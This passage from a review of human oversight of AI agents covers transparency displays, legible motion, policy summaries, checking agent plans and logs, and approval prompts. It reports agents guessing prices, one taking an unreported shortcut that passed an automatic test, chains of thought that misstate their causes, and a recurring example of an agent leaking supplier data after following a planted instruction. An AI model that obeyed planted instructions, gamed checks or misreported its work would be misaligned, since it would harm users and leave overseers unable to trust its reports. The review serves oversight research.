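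Where the information appears may also matter. Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. In the first two experiments, the displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled, among other additions. Operators responded faster, detected more problems and found the work less demanding. In the third, separate screens described an agent that ran the whole plant, and operators detected fewer problems and checked less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant. But the type of agent also changed, so it is hard to know which change was responsible. In the vehicle experiments, the bar graphs were also separate from the map, yet they saved people time.

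Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but few of these experiments test it. People choosing vehicles had between 24 and 60 seconds for each decision and usually had nothing else to do. RoboLeader's simulation paused while participants decided. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in their group's earlier work, transparency did not make up for the harm done by high time pressure or a second task. The favourable results therefore apply better to someone like the accountant, who can let a request wait, than to a pilot.

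Some people may also use a detailed display better than others. In unpublished data, Tatasciore and colleagues found that such displays most helped people who were good at concentrating on relevant information and ignoring the rest. This fits the idea that extra detail competes for attention, but the finding should be confirmed before anyone uses it to select or train overseers.

### The trade-off as an information bottleneck

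An idea from information theory, the information bottleneck, gives a more precise way to think about how much to show. Suppose X is everything the agent could report, T is what the display shows, and Y is what the overseer has to find out. A good display keeps what T reveals about Y and drops as much of the rest of X as possible. In words:

cost of a display = information shown − β × information relevant to the decision,

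or in symbols:

L = I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y).

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if both answers are equally likely. The number β sets how much weight a relevant bit gets relative to the burden of taking in one more bit. The best display has the lowest L.

Suppose the accountant needs to know whether report.csv contains raw supplier rows and considers both answers equally likely. A warning label that is always right gives her one relevant bit of information. Ten unrelated yes-or-no details would add ten more bits to the display but would not help her answer the question.

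| Display | Bits shown | Relevant bits | L if β = 5 | L if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label only | 1 | 1 | −4 | −19 |
| Label and ten details | 11 | 1 | 6 | −9 |

When β is 5, the cluttered display is worse than a blank one because finding the answer takes more effort than it is worth. If a leak would be serious enough to raise β to 20, the cluttered display is worth reading, but the label alone is still best. RoboLeader's messages fit this pattern, since the reason helped people decide, while its age mostly gave them more to think about.

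The formula measures bits rather than effort, so it can't explain why Gegoff and colleagues' participants found more information less tiring. A graph may contain as many bits as a paragraph but take much less time to read. Using the formula also requires the designer to know in advance which question matters. If the designer lets the agent choose what to leave out, an agent that has mistaken a planted instruction for a real one may omit the detail that would have exposed the mistake. The label on report.csv would therefore have to come from something other than the agent, such as a separate program that scans outgoing files for supplier data.

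## Predicting what an agent will do next

An agent that has followed a planted instruction may show a misleading forecast of its own actions, so overseers also need to predict those actions themselves. An accountant who expects a short file of totals will notice one with thousands of rows, but probably wouldn't without that expectation. Much of the research on prediction concerns autopilots, robots and game-playing programs, whose possible next actions are much easier to list than those of a language model.

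### Automation surprises in the cockpit

By the 1980s, airliners had flight management systems, computers that can fly an aircraft along a programmed route. These systems have many modes, settings that determine what the automation controls and what targets it follows. Sometimes the aircraft did something the crew didn't expect, or failed to do something they expected, which researchers call an automation surprise. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the crew loses track of which mode is active or what it will do.

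Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected examples from 135 Boeing 737 pilots. In one, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew hadn't changed the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots worked out why and started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

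Other surprises didn't require a mistake in programming the computer. In 28 reports, the system changed modes by itself, either because it reached a target or to protect the aircraft. For example, if a steep climb pushes the speed outside its target range, the system leaves the mode that holds the rate of climb, and the rate can then change sharply without anyone touching the controls. Claude Code's auto mode also switches back to manual approval by itself after blocking several actions, though this usually causes a delay at worst.

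Sarter and Woods then had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and asked them questions along the way. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in aircraft with this kind of automation, and six were finishing their training. Most easily handled routine tasks such as changing the route, but they were much worse at predicting what the automation would do. During takeoff, a display shows a series of mode labels that help pilots check that the automation is working. Only five of the 20 could predict the two most important labels, and only one could predict the whole series.

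Before takeoff, the pilots also had to say how they would abort it at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the thrust and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which at that speed would push the throttles forward again. Three pilots realised they had missed this step when asked about it directly. Of the four who mentioned it unprompted, one thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

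A pilot who can't list the labels in advance may still fly safely by recognising a wrong label when it appears. The throttle answers are more worrying, because an aborted takeoff leaves little time to work out why the engines are speeding up. Some pilots knew the relevant facts but couldn't apply them, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge. Sarter and Woods blame gaps in the pilots' mental models and displays that gave too little feedback. Poor feedback also makes it harder to learn from experience, and the situations that would expose a misunderstanding rarely come up in normal flying.

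Practice alone doesn't seem to make complex automation predictable. When Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the 1980s, about 55% said the automation still surprised them after more than a year on the plane.

### Predictable and legible motion

Designers can also make a machine easier to predict by changing how it behaves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people easily confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

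A robot hand that reaches straight for a cup is predictable. But if another cup is nearby, the straight reach isn't very legible, because for much of the way the hand could be going for either. Swinging out to one side first makes the goal clearer, although most people wouldn't expect the hand to move that way.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into formulas. They assume that observers expect a robot to act efficiently, so every path has a cost, such as its length. A path is then more predictable the lower its cost:

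predictability = exp(−cost of the path).

To infer the goal, the observer considers how well the movement so far would fit an efficient path to each possible goal. If the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, then

People can better predict what an agent will do next if they can infer its goal from its movement so far. If an agent starts at S and is now at Q, the probability of each possible goal can be estimated as follows: P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−cost so far − lowest cost from Q to goal) / exp(−lowest cost from S to goal). Cost can be any measure the agent tends to keep low, such as distance travelled. A goal is more probable if it was likely before the agent moved, and if the agent's path so far, completed by the best route from Q, adds little to the lowest possible cost of reaching that goal from S.

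P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results for all the goals until they add up to 1.

Suppose a green cup is four units ahead of the hand and three to the right, and a red cup is four ahead and three to the left. Both are five units away, and the observer considers them equally likely. Most of the formula then cancels out, leaving

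P(green) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(distance left to red − distance left to green))).

The table compares two ways of starting to reach for the green cup.

| After moving one unit | Straight towards green | Directly to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left to green | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Distance left to red | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| P(green) | 69% | 77% |
| Total path if the hand then goes straight to green | 5.0 | 5.5 |

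The sideways start makes the path half a unit longer but tells the observer more. To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over the entire movement, giving more weight to the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | movement up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

where f(t) is a weight that falls over time.

The experiment used videos of a dot, a robot called HERB and a human arm, each reaching for one of two objects. It recruited 432 people, some of whom had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored nothing. People scored an average of 6.75 on legible paths and 5.73 on predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The effect was real but small, and the type of path explained about 2% of the variation in scores.

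Other participants rated how well each path matched what they had expected. The straight path scored higher for the dot, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different path. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formulas are only useful if the designer knows what observers consider efficient, and observers may not agree on that for an unfamiliar robot.

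Exaggerating the motion also stops helping after a point. In a follow-up with 90 people, a very large detour made viewers less confident than a moderate one did, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. The formula can't reproduce this sensible reaction because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list.

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, found signs that predictable and legible motion improved performance and trust in a physical task that people shared with a robot. But the thesis extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception, where a robot moves to suggest the wrong goal. An overseer can therefore rely on legible behaviour only if the developers designed the agent to reveal its real goal and nobody has tampered with it since.

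### Correcting the person's map

Sometimes an agent's plan surprises people because they lack a fact that the agent has. The agent could choose a plan they would expect, even if it is worse, or explain why its plan is different. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the person and the agent have different models of the task. It proposes explaining the plan by finding the smallest correction to the person's model that makes the plan look like the best one.

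A robot called Fetch, for example, has to tuck in its arm and crouch before moving, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this would see the tucking as a waste of time. Telling them that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in is enough to make its plan look right.

In symbols, let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The agent's plan is the cheapest in its own model, but not in the person's:

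C(π, M_agent) = C\*(M_agent), but C(π, M_person) > C\*(M_person).

The explanation is the smallest set of corrections E, all taken from the agent's model, for which

C(π, M_person + E) = C\*(M_person + E).

A later study, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), had participants explain plans to a teammate with a different map. To illustrate the method, suppose an agent sends a delivery van by the ring road and the dispatcher wonders why.

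| Route | Dispatcher's model | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 minutes | Closed |
| Old town | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Ring road | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Harbour | 10 + 10 = 20 minutes | 4 + 16 = 20 minutes |

The two models differ on the bridge, the old town and both halves of the harbour route. If the agent mentions only the bridge, the dispatcher will still prefer the old town. If it also says that the old town now takes 20 minutes, the ring road becomes the fastest route on the dispatcher's map. Those two corrections are the smallest complete explanation, so the agent can leave out the harbour.

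Further information can undo a complete explanation, even if everything in it was true. If the dispatcher later hears that the first half of the harbour route takes only four minutes, that route will seem to take 14 minutes and the ring road will look like the wrong choice again. To prevent this, the agent would also have to mention that the second half takes 16 minutes. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation "monotonic" if no remaining difference can undo it. Monotonic explanations are safer but usually longer.

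This kind of explanation helps people predict what an agent will do because it corrects the facts they base their predictions on. A dispatcher who knows that the bridge is closed can also predict tomorrow's routes, which they couldn't do if they had only been told that the ring road is fastest.

The agent has to know what the dispatcher believes, though. The 2017 paper assumes that it does, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the agent can. Several explanations may also be equally short. A survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), cites research in which people valued such explanations differently even though they were equivalent in theory. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead describes a method in which the user decides which difference needs explaining by asking questions such as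 "why not go through the old town?", which the planner treats as extra constraints on the plan.

The bigger problem for oversight is that the corrections bring the person's model closer to the agent's, whether or not the agent's is right. If the bridge reopened this morning and the agent's map is out of date, a perfect explanation will lead the dispatcher to accept a bad route. The dispatcher can at least check whether the bridge is closed, much like the fog in the RoboLeader experiment. Chakraborti and colleagues also allow for the person to dispute the explanation and correct the agent.

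### Summaries of the moments that matter

People can also learn to predict an agent by watching it, but this is slow because most of what it does is uneventful. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a policy summary is a short selection of clips that show how the agent behaves in different situations. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced a program that selects the clips automatically.

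Their method is for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, known as reinforcement learning. Many such agents estimate the total future reward they can expect after each possible action, called its Q-value. HIGHLIGHTS considers a situation s important if the choice of action a makes a big difference:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

Importance is the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man is in an empty corridor and estimates its best move at 510 points and its worst at 500. The importance is 10. Next to a ghost, the best move might be worth 500 points and the worst 100, for an importance of 400, so the program would choose the situation with the ghost.

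In the experiment, the program ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps each. A variant also selects for variety by comparing each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeping the more important of the two. This prevents five nearly identical escapes from a ghost from filling the summary.

Participants chose which of two Pac-Man agents should play for them. They picked the better player more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the opening moments of play, and a variant that showed more varied clips helped further. But people can know which agent is better without knowing what it will do. *I Don't Think So* (2021) also points out that two agents can act alike in the most important situations, and so produce similar summaries, even if one is much better overall.

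The importance score has other weaknesses. Amir and Amir acknowledge that it is sensitive to the number of available actions. When there are more actions, one of them is more likely to be terrible, which raises the score even if the agent would never choose that action. Important moments can also be poor choices for showing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) found that after a single different action in such moments, the agents tended to return straight to their original path, so the two versions looked almost the same.

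The most serious weakness for an overseer is probably that the score depends on the agent's own estimates. If training gave the agent no reason to distinguish sending totals from sending raw supplier rows, it would value both actions about equally. The importance score would then be close to zero, and the summary would leave out the situation the accountant most needs to see.

### Predicting actions from examples

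In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), people saw examples of an agent's behaviour, predicted its actions in other situations and explained their reasoning. Some looked for a similar situation among the examples and assumed the agent would do the same. Others tried to work out its goal. In one task, they concluded that the goal was to stop on the nearest blue square, and predicted that the agent would take the shortest route there.

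People who predict by copying from examples need examples that resemble the case they will face. Inferring a goal works in a wider range of cases, but people who infer the wrong goal make confident mistakes. In the invoice case, "it wants to send the auditor a report" fits everything the agent has done so far but gives no information about what the report will contain.

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) tested whether summaries help people recognise when to take over from a simulated self-driving car. The car drove well in three of four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude rule and only accelerated or only braked.

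The researchers scored possible summaries by training a simple program on the clips in each one and then testing how well it predicted the car's actions elsewhere:

score = average of log P(action | situation).

P is the probability that the program assigned to the action the car took. A summary therefore scores well if someone who had seen only that summary could predict the car's actions, assuming that people learn from clips roughly as the program does.

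Participants watched a summary of five clips and then compared pairs of paused scenes, choosing the one in which they would take over. People who had seen a high-scoring summary recognised the problem in the left lane more often than those who had seen a low-scoring one (160 participants, p = 0.02). This shows that the choice of examples matters, but it doesn't show how much a summary helps compared with having none. The task was easier than real supervision because participants had time to think and only had to choose between two scenes.

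An earlier pilot study showed how examples can mislead. If a summary contained a crash, people tended to associate the agent with crashes and overlook its speed and lane changes.

Telling people what an agent values doesn't always let them predict what it will do. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) gave people simplified explanations of an agent's reward function, the rule that sets its reward in each situation. In both of the study's tasks, people better understood which features mattered when the explanation preserved the rewards more accurately. But on a measure based on the agent's policy, greater accuracy was linked to better understanding only in a task about moving around a grid, not in one about collecting coloured samples. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the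 colour task's more complicated graphics caused this difference.

### Language-model agents

None of these experiments with robots, games and simulated cars involved an agent built on a language model. Vafa and colleagues and Dreyfuss and Raux surveyed people about language models, but asked whether a model would answer a single question correctly, not what an agent would do over a long job. The experiments' methods also rely on things that a language-model agent usually lacks, such as a short list of goals or a Q-value for every action. An agent that can write emails and run commands has practically unlimited options.

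The reasoning behind legibility still applies, as long as the overseer considers the right goals. Suppose the accountant thinks there is a 1% chance that something has led the agent to leak data, and that copying raw rows into the report is 50 times as likely if it has. After seeing the copying, she should put the chance of a leak at

(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 34%.

That is easily enough to justify opening the file. But if she has never considered that a leak could happen, its probability starts at zero, and under the formula it stays at zero whatever the agent does. Teaching overseers what can go wrong may therefore help more than making the agent's behaviour clearer.

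The principle of model reconciliation still applies here, although nobody can calculate the differences between the accountant's model and the agent's when neither exists as a list of facts. An agent can be designed to report the assumptions most likely to surprise her, such as "the auditor needs individual rows". She would still have to check them against the company's rules.

Policy summaries would need a different way to choose examples. Instead of relying on the agent's own estimates, developers could run it on many test jobs and let people who know the work pick the runs with the most serious consequences. Because a language-model agent can act differently when it repeats the same job, the summary should also include how often each outcome occurred. A clip of one leak is much more informative if the accountant knows whether it happened in one run out of 50 or in 20 of them.

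Predicting every step of a long job is probably unrealistic. Someone who predicts each step correctly 90% of the time would get ten steps in a row right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), if the errors are independent. But an accountant overseeing an agent doesn't need to predict each command, only whether supplier data will leave the company. She can also ask the agent to write a plan before it starts, then compare its actions with the plan.

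## Checking the plans and logs of language-model agents

An overseer can compare an agent's actions with its written plan, and most current agents also keep a log of those actions. People who have both the plan and the log still accept many wrong results, even though the two together should allow an accountant, for example, to spot a leak.

### What users see

Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft, uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. It begins with a plan that the user can edit. While it works, one panel lists each action with a short explanation and groups the actions under summaries. Another panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots. The agent asks permission before irreversible actions and finishes by writing an answer with a summary of what it did.

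According to *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex mostly give users a long log and a finished result. Office agents may show even less. A typical spreadsheet agent changes the cells directly and then writes a summary.

Software around the model can record an agent's commands, file changes and screenshots, but the model itself writes the plan, explanations and summaries. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users, who doubted agent-written summaries because these often described actions without verifiable evidence.

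The full record of an agent's work is usually too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to name two cities. Watching an agent live isn't much easier. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but most found its running log illegible.

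### Errors that people miss

Three studies of Magentic-UI, with 12 participants each, measured how well people find errors in agents' plans and logs. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had used agents before, so they probably had an advantage over most users. In the first study, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants ran three tasks at once with the standard display and could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again.

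| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll through the appetizer section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent often guessed the youth price when it couldn't find it |

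The agent guessed the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

It was also unclear which answer was correct, because the aquarium charges different prices on different days and participants disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored such choices generously, so stricter scoring would have counted more results as wrong. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the display contributed to these failures.

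The second study tested three shorter ways to present a finished run. A flowchart showed the main steps. A "citation" view explained the answer in a paragraph linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

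| View | Wrong answers recognised | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took the longest. However, each view had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

For the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the full trace. Users could click on a requirement to go to the relevant text and screenshot. A symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this view and four with the standard trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

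| | Standard trace | Redesigned view | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. The time saving is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero (no saving). The interval for the difference in confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero.

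The published averages also imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either view. Accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two more right answers. Gegoff and colleagues saw the same pattern with their vehicle displays, which helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. Here, people who missed an error also felt surer of themselves, so they would have had less reason to look again.

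The researchers prepared the redesigned view by hand. An automatic version would add mistakes of its own, so these results may be better than a real product would achieve.

### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One thought the steps were much the same as those they would have taken themselves. But an agent can choose the right steps and then misread a page or invent a price. Checking the choice of steps is therefore a less reliable way to judge an agent than a colleague, who can usually carry out the steps they choose.

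Suppose 80% of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of those cases but also in 85% of the cases where the answer is wrong. The chance that an answer is right, given a reasonable-looking process, is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) ≈ 82%.

Seeing the process has raised the chance by only two percentage points, though the reader may feel they have checked the answer. A summary makes this worse by leaving out the details that distinguish right runs from wrong ones. For example, "Looked up ticket prices" describes both a run that found the youth price and a run that guessed it.

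A trace also directs attention to what the agent did, but many errors are omissions. Participants wanted to know which sources the agent hadn't opened and what it had looked for but not found. The specification helped because it started from what the answer needed. But the researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. In the invoice case, a tick beside "totals only" would be worse than no tick if the tick came from the agent.

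People's preferences are a poor guide to which format will help them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people worked solutions in six formats, some with a planted error. People preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often judged correct solutions to be wrong, and they trusted the solutions highly but were less willing to check them. The problems had only about four steps, so plain reasoning may lose its advantage in a log of several thousand words.

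### Editing the plan

If people struggle to check a finished run, they might do better by correcting the plan beforehand. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The agent ran in a simulation and used GPT-3.5, an old model.

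Three of the initial plans had flaws, but between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each flawed one. Being able to edit made no significant difference to trust. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look correct.

Letting people edit the agent's plans helped with one flawed plan but made all three good plans worse on average. The flawed plan, for a currency task, put two transactions into one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. Among people who could edit the plan, 10–13% got the right result, compared with none of those who couldn't. The flaw was hard to spot without remembering a rule from the tutorial, so this result partly reflects how well people had learned the system. Among the good plans, the success rate for setting an alarm fell from 89–95% without editing to 75–82% with it.

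Checking each action helped most where the plan was sound and the agent carried it out badly. For a trip to Japan, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 23% of people who could correct its actions got the right result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. Overall, people involved in both planning and execution succeeded 56% of the time, and full automation succeeded 54% of the time. The difference wasn't significant, and the people involved in both reported a higher workload.

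Current agents make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these, so the success rates are out of date. The finding about plausible plans may hold for longer, because it depends on how people read plans. As in the invoice case, a good plan could still lead to a wrong result, which happened in about a third of the cases with a top-rated plan.

### Taking part step by step

A person can also follow the work as it happens, without reading every command. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built Pista, a Microsoft Excel agent that stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. The user sees what it did and why, along with the formula and cells involved, and can ask a question or correct that step. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them and keeps the original version for comparison.

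Pista's approach is a practical way to set how large an "action" should be on a display. If one formula fills 500 cells, Pista shows the formula once instead of highlighting 500 changes. For the accountant, the equivalent would be "copied every row and column of the supplier table into report.csv", which is short and reveals the problem.

Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with the same agent without these features. They completed about the same share of the requirements, 53% with Pista and 50% without. But with Pista they explained in more depth what the agent had done, making an average of 4.4 relevant points compared with 2.9 (p = 0.015). Some of this difference may have come from people repeating explanations they had just read.

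Participants also said that working step by step exposed errors they would have missed in a later review. One noticed a decision about conditional formatting that they wouldn't have thought to check. Several credited the list of open questions that Pista shows before it starts, such as how to treat missing values. Participants found more problems per session with Pista (2.1 against 1.8), but Sabouri and colleagues don't report this difference as significant, and the count includes problems that Pista flagged itself. One participant trusted Pista enough to check less thoroughly, which could cancel out the benefit over time.

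Taking part takes effort, so another approach is to point out only the agent's unstated choices. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a panel in which a second model reads the agent's work and lists decisions that the user's instructions left open. They tested it with 16 people who were making short videos or simple web tools. Six discovered a decision they didn't want while the agent was still running, and one said that without Sidecar they had understood what the agent was building only when they saw the result. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. One designer found Sidecar's points about an algorithm irrelevant because she had deliberately left such things to the agent. She wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and font.

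The study didn't score the finished videos and tools, so we don't know whether catching these decisions made them better. In the invoice case, a separate model might well have listed "included individual supplier rows" as a choice nobody asked for. But that model would also have read the vendor's note, and the hidden instructions might have misled it too.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

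Passi and Singh watched scientists check agents in a computational biology laboratory that tests systems such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. They divide oversight into steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing after it.

In the clearest case of auditing, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed an automatic test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they checked how the agent had produced the numbers.

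People in the Magentic-UI studies accepted a wrong answer after seeing a sensible process. Here, the agent's answer was correct, which hid a flawed process that could easily give a wrong result with other flies. The scientists noticed the flaw because they knew exactly which step the process needed. An auditor is more likely to catch such a flaw by asking "did it calculate an average for each fly?" than by asking whether the log looks reasonable.

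The lead researcher used a simple graph for monitoring instead of a full log. A fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so the line for one front leg should rise as the line for the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The accountant could use the number of rows in report.csv as a similar check, since a file of totals should be short.

A quick check like this can miss small errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The graph would still look right, but the labels would describe the wrong moments. Similarly, a short file can still contain the wrong totals.

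To steer the agent, the scientists had to decide how much to tell it in advance. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the form of the result, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps and helpful code. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The scientists also worried that a very detailed prompt would give away the solution they were testing for. The accountant doesn't have that worry, but writing out every step would remove much of the benefit of delegating. She would do better to spell out the rules the agent can't guess, such as "the auditor may see only totals", and leave the arithmetic to the agent.

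These cases come from one laboratory whose staff were looking for failures. Most users have less time and reason to examine a result that seems fine. Passi and Singh therefore want developers to make it easy to trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it, and employers to give overseers time for checking. They observe that developers tend to add pause buttons and confirmation prompts, which are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

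### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique known as chain of thought. This reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects what led the model to its answer. It can be convincing without being faithful. For example, an agent that copied individual rows to obey a planted instruction might write that it copied them because the auditor needs them to verify the totals.

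Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that a model's chain of thought can misrepresent the factors that determined its answer. They therefore treat written reasoning as a way to check an answer, without assuming it records the model's internal computation. Passi and Singh go further and call such reasoning a poor, and possibly harmful, substitute for a proper audit, because it may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

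Their criticism is mainly about explanations that a model writes after the work is done. Unlike these explanations, reasoning written beforehand can influence what the model does, because the model reads it while producing the answer. But a model can also leave an important factor out of this earlier reasoning, and the reader has no way to tell that it's missing.

Users may not see the original reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that mainstream products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps. If a product shows a summary instead, the summary may leave out a sentence that would have worried an overseer.

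Written reasoning is still useful for checking an agent. If an agent writes that it is copying raw rows because a vendor's note told it to, the accountant should stop it, even if that is not the whole explanation. She can also check the agent's arithmetic and factual claims without knowing how the model arrived at them. But she would be wrong to treat the absence of a suspicious reason as evidence that all is well.

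Interpretability researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works, instead of relying on what it writes. Some of their methods translate parts of this activity into text, but a translation can be wrong or leave something out. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers. The accountant has simpler evidence, because she can open report.csv and see the raw rows, whatever reason the agent gives for including them.

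## Approving or refusing single actions

A person can approve or refuse an action in a second, but to judge it well they need to know what the user has ruled out, exactly what the agent is about to do, and how the earlier steps connect the two. Hossain and colleagues point out that a conventional approval request covers only what the agent is about to do, and only in part.

### What a request leaves out

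Approval requests often don't show what effect the action will have. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that asks to run "make clean && make", a routine command that removes old build files and compiles the program again. What "clean" removes depends on a file in the project. In one project the command deletes only the build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history, but the person sees the same request in both cases.

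Longer commands can be hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the coding agent Codex only had to replace one word in a file but asked permission to run a dense script with its own error handling. The paper also analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed everything in advance (known as "YOLO mode"), and in 31 the request gave the user too little information (a few reports involved both). Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% of it was permanent.

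These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people post about a wiped drive but not about a request they sensibly refused. Zhong and colleagues found faults in the model or the software around it more often than in the user's review. Asking the agent to describe the effect may not be enough, because in 68% of the reported cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

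The approval request the accountant received also left out her own rule about totals and the step that put raw rows into report.csv. She may have given the rule hours earlier, with dozens of other requests in between.

### Adding the missing facts

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published an experiment on the effect of including such facts in approval requests. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen. The simplest showed only a short description of the action. The most complete, which they call a consent ledger, quoted the user's original instructions and combined the relevant steps into one statement. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't show that this broke the rule, so people still had to work that out.

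Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

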